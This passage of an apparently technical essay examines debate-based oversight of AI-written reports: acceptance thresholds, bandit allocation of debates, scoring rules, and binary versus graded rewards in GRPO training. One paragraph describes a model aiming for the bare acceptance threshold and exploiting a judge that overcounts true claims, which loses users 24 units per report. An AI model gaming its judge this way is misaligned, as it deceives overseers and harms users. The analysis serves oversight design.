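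The trainer also needs a default for reports on which neither answer is defensible. With ρ limited to 10, an honest debater can defend a no at 72 if at most 69 claims hold, and a yes if at least 79 do. If the trainer rejects every report in between, the worst mistake is rejecting one with 78 true claims, which would have gained 24 units. If the trainer accepts them all, the worst mistake is accepting one with 70, which loses only 8. Accepting looks like the better default, but it relies on a debater who always defends a no when that answer is defensible.

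The same idea helps a trainer divide a limited number of debates among many reports. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study a learner who takes noisy measurements of several items and must sort them into those above a threshold and those below. They compare this to an exam, as opposed to a contest for a fixed number of places. A measurement could be a debate about one randomly drawn claim. Mistakes on items within a distance ε of the threshold cost nothing, and the difficulty of the whole problem is

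*H* = Σ 1/(margin + ε)²

With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, an item exactly at the threshold adds 400 to *H*, and an item 0.2 away adds 16. Without the tolerance, no number of measurements could settle the first item. At each step, the algorithm adds ε to each item's estimated margin, multiplies the sum by the square root of the number of times that item has been measured, and measures the item with the smallest result. Locatelli and colleagues proved that this method is close to the best possible, but it still measures the item at the threshold about 25 times as often as the item 0.2 away.

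*Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of misclassified items. Neither method weights a mistake by how far the item is from the threshold. A trainer who loses less from mistakes near the threshold could give up sooner on the closest items.

### When close calls matter

Some losses jump at the threshold. Suppose a regulator fines the user 50 units for publishing a report with fewer than 72 true claims. Accepting a report with 71 then loses the user 54 units instead of 4, and the debate is still hard, with a ρ of 25. If the trainer requires 78 true claims instead, ρ for the same report falls to about 3.6. But the trainer then turns away reports with 72 to 77 true claims, each of which would have gained the user at most 20 units.

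The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for debate. The main argument covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage, and the sketch treats large losses separately. It proposes holding several debates about a research paper written by an AI agent and using the paper only if it passes all of them. If the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction and the errors are independent, three debates let through 0.1% of bad papers but also block 27% of good ones.

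Uncertainty about the value can make the answer to a threshold debate misleading. Suppose again that a report depends on one dataset and has a 60% chance of containing 80 true claims and a 40% chance of containing only 20. The threshold is 64 when *c* = 2, so a judge who gives the more likely answer will say yes. But accepting the report gains 48 units in the good case and loses 132 in the bad one, for an average loss of 24. In Ehm and colleagues' examples, the decision to take a bet with fixed winnings and a fixed stake depends on the chance of clearing the threshold, while the decision to make an investment whose gains and losses grow with the margin depends on the average value. The trainer can estimate that average with debates about randomly drawn claims.

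Small losses also add up over many decisions, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose a trainer has thousands of reports with true counts spread evenly from 12 claims below the threshold to 12 above. With *c* = 3, perfect decisions would gain an average of 12 units per report. A judge whose error rate falls linearly from 50% at the threshold to zero at 12 claims away would lose an average of 4 units per report, a third of the possible gain.

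One debate can still be enough when the trainer is unsure about the costs. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, accepting has the same expected gain as if *c* were 2, so the trainer can hold one debate at 64. Averaging the two thresholds, 48 and 72, would wrongly give 60. Two people who disagree about *c* may need two debates, one at 48 and one at 72. If the verdicts match, both people want the same decision. The example report passes at 48 and fails at 72, so the two people want different decisions, and a more precise rating wouldn't change that.

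The most serious problem arises when a model can aim for the threshold. If every accepted report earns the same reward, the model has no reason to go beyond 72 true claims. At exactly 72, accepting gains the user nothing and ρ for a yes is 72, so the trainer has to settle extremely hard debates about worthless reports. If the judge also credits every report with six more true claims than it contains, the model can stop at 66, and the user then loses 24 units on each accepted report.

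### Many users and later decisions

A single verdict is also insufficient if several people use the same report for different purposes. With *b* = 1, a user who loses 1 from each false claim needs at least 48 true claims, and a user who loses 5 needs at least 80. A yes at 48 is enough for the first user but gives the second very little information. The same problem arises with later decisions, such as whether to publish a report that the trainer has accepted as a draft.

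If the trainer knows every user's threshold, a binary search over the thresholds can determine whether the report meets each one. Fifteen users with thresholds at the steps of the example report's ladder would need only four debates. If the trainer doesn't know who will use the report, a numerical rating is more useful, since each user can compare it with their own threshold.

Forecasting theory makes this connection exact. A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the statistician Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every such rule is a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions at different thresholds. In the decision at threshold θ, a user acts if the forecast is above θ. The loss is θ if the user acts and the event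 doesn't happen, and 1 − θ if the user doesn't act and the event happens.

Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens. Users with thresholds above 0.7 didn't act, and each loses 1 − θ. If every threshold has a weight of 2, the total is

2 ∫₀.₇¹ (1 − θ) dθ = 0.3² = 0.09

This is the squared error of the forecast, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) contrasts this with the logarithmic score, which weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and so counts users who act on very small or very large probabilities much more.

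Ehm and colleagues extended the result from probabilities to estimates of any average quantity, so it is relevant to ratings. If the trainer records 0.75 for the example report, only users with thresholds between 2/3 and 0.75 make the wrong decision, and each loses in proportion to how far their threshold is above 2/3. Adding up those losses with a weight of 2 gives (0.75 − 2/3)², or about 0.007.

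This also suggests how precise a rating should be. If users' thresholds are spread evenly, halving the rating's error cuts their total loss to a quarter, because half as many users decide wrongly and each loses half as much. But it also roughly doubles the total work of a search. The error that best balances loss against work is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of users, so it takes eight times as many users to justify halving it.

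Users' thresholds aren't always evenly spread. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) gives an example in which users with thresholds above about 8 should prefer one forecaster and users with lower thresholds should prefer another. A trainer can put more weight on the thresholds that matter, but these may differ between groups of users. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) considers several groups with different threshold distributions. Its proposed score weights each threshold according to the group that cares most about it and keeps a minimum weight everywhere else. In an example with three groups, this cut the worst-case bound on any group's losses by 30% compared with equal weights. In simulations, however, it didn't reliably produce the best model.

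Sharma also shows why a good rating is not ideal for a single fixed decision. Halving the error in a rating cuts its squared error to a quarter but only halves the worst possible loss at a particular threshold. A trainer who knows the threshold should therefore run a debate on that threshold directly.

### Picking the best of many

To choose one option out of many, the trainer needs pairwise debates. With a judge who never errs, picking the best of *n* options takes at least *n* − 1 debates, because every option except the winner must lose at least once and each debate has only one loser. A knockout tournament reaches this minimum. With 16 reports, it takes 15 debates in four rounds. The trainer can then use one threshold debate to find out whether the winner is good enough to use.

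Four rounds are as vulnerable to random errors as the four steps of a binary search. At an error rate of 10%, the best report wins 66% of the time. Holding five debates per match raises this to 97% and takes 75 debates in total. As with accepting and rejecting, a mistake between two nearly equal reports does little harm. A systematic mistake is more dangerous here because a larger pool is more likely to contain a report that fools the judge.

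### Thresholds as training rewards

A model may learn nothing from decisions about its outputs, even if each decision is correct. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the differences are zero and provide no training signal.

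With a fixed threshold, all of a model's samples get the same verdict more often as the model improves. With eight samples, this happens less than 1% of the time if half of the model's answers pass, but 66% of the time if 95% pass. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, sampling eight answers to each, and found identical rewards in 58.8% of training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

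A threshold that is too high causes the same problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that solved 0.08% of its problems, so 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer. *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives the average size of the signal under GRPO as 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a pass rate *p*, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.44 at 95%.

Experiments don't consistently favour replacing a binary reward with a graded one. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the final models performed almost equally, solving 40.9% of problems on the first try with the graded reward and 40.6% with the binary one. With a second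 base model, the binary reward did better, by 46.4% to 44.2%. The share of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct, because crude shortcuts could pass many tests and a nearly correct program could fail most of them.

Graded and binary rewards also differed little in two smaller comparisons. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which covers question answering, graded rewards averaged 48.2 and binary rewards 48.0. In *R3S* (2026), which rewards translations of maths problems, graded rewards averaged 46.8 and binary rewards 47.4.

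Partial credit can even hinder a model's learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow two instructions in the same response, such as starting it with a verb. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. If the instructions were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work well. Shang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that mediocre answers can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if they are much more common at first than the best answer.

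In the code and instruction-following tasks, only complete success counted, so the goal was a threshold at the top of the scale. The case for graded rewards is stronger when partial success is useful. In *MedLoc-R1*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw boxes around features in medical images. The quality of a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over ten quality thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

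| Training reward | Skin images | Heel X-rays | Thyroid scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 31.9 | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| Threshold rising on a timetable | 65.5 | 38.6 | 21.9 |
| The quality score itself | 66.7 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| Threshold rising as the model improves | 73.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

With the fixed threshold, 66.8% of the boxes on heel X-rays reached a quality of 0.5, but only 4.2% reached 0.8. The best method started with a threshold of 0.3 and raised it towards 0.8 only when enough recent boxes passed, the pass rate was steady, and the average quality was at least 0.1 above the current threshold. The last condition stops the threshold from rising when the model's boxes barely pass.

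A debate can't measure a report's value exactly, the way a computer can measure the quality of a box. The most informative threshold is the one that about half of the model's reports pass. If the reports are similar, their values are all close to that threshold and the debates are hard. A moving threshold therefore helps most while the model's reports still vary a lot.

Random thresholds keep some incentive to improve at every level, but the trainer has to decide whether the reports in a group share a threshold. Suppose the best report in a group has 68 true claims and the worst has 60. If all the reports share one threshold, drawn from 1 to 96, the best passes and the worst fails on only one draw in 12, but the reverse never happens. If each report gets its own threshold, the best alone passes 27% of the time and the worst alone passes 18% of the time. The average difference in reward is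 still 1/12, but most of the variation in that difference comes from the luck of the draw.

Drawing a shared threshold from a range near the model's current level combines the two methods. A threshold drawn from 57 to 72 would separate those two reports half the time. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each draw counts, so the model no longer learns to maximise exactly the average value. RLOO, which Li, Liu and colleagues also tested, avoids this because it only subtracts the average of the other rewards.

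The trainer should also draw the threshold after the model has finished its report, so that the model can't tailor the report to it. An experiment on a related task suggests that announcing a random threshold may not work well anyway. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, told a model to answer maths questions only if its confidence was above a random threshold *t*. A right answer earned 1, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*). The model hardly adjusted to the threshold and declined too often even when *t* was 0. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another experiment in which a single model told the penalty responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties.

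Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence *p* and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds. With evenly spread thresholds, the result is a proper scoring rule that gives 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. The model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues could compute the average exactly because they knew whether each answer was right. With reports, the average over all thresholds is the value itself, which the trainer would still have to estimate through debate.
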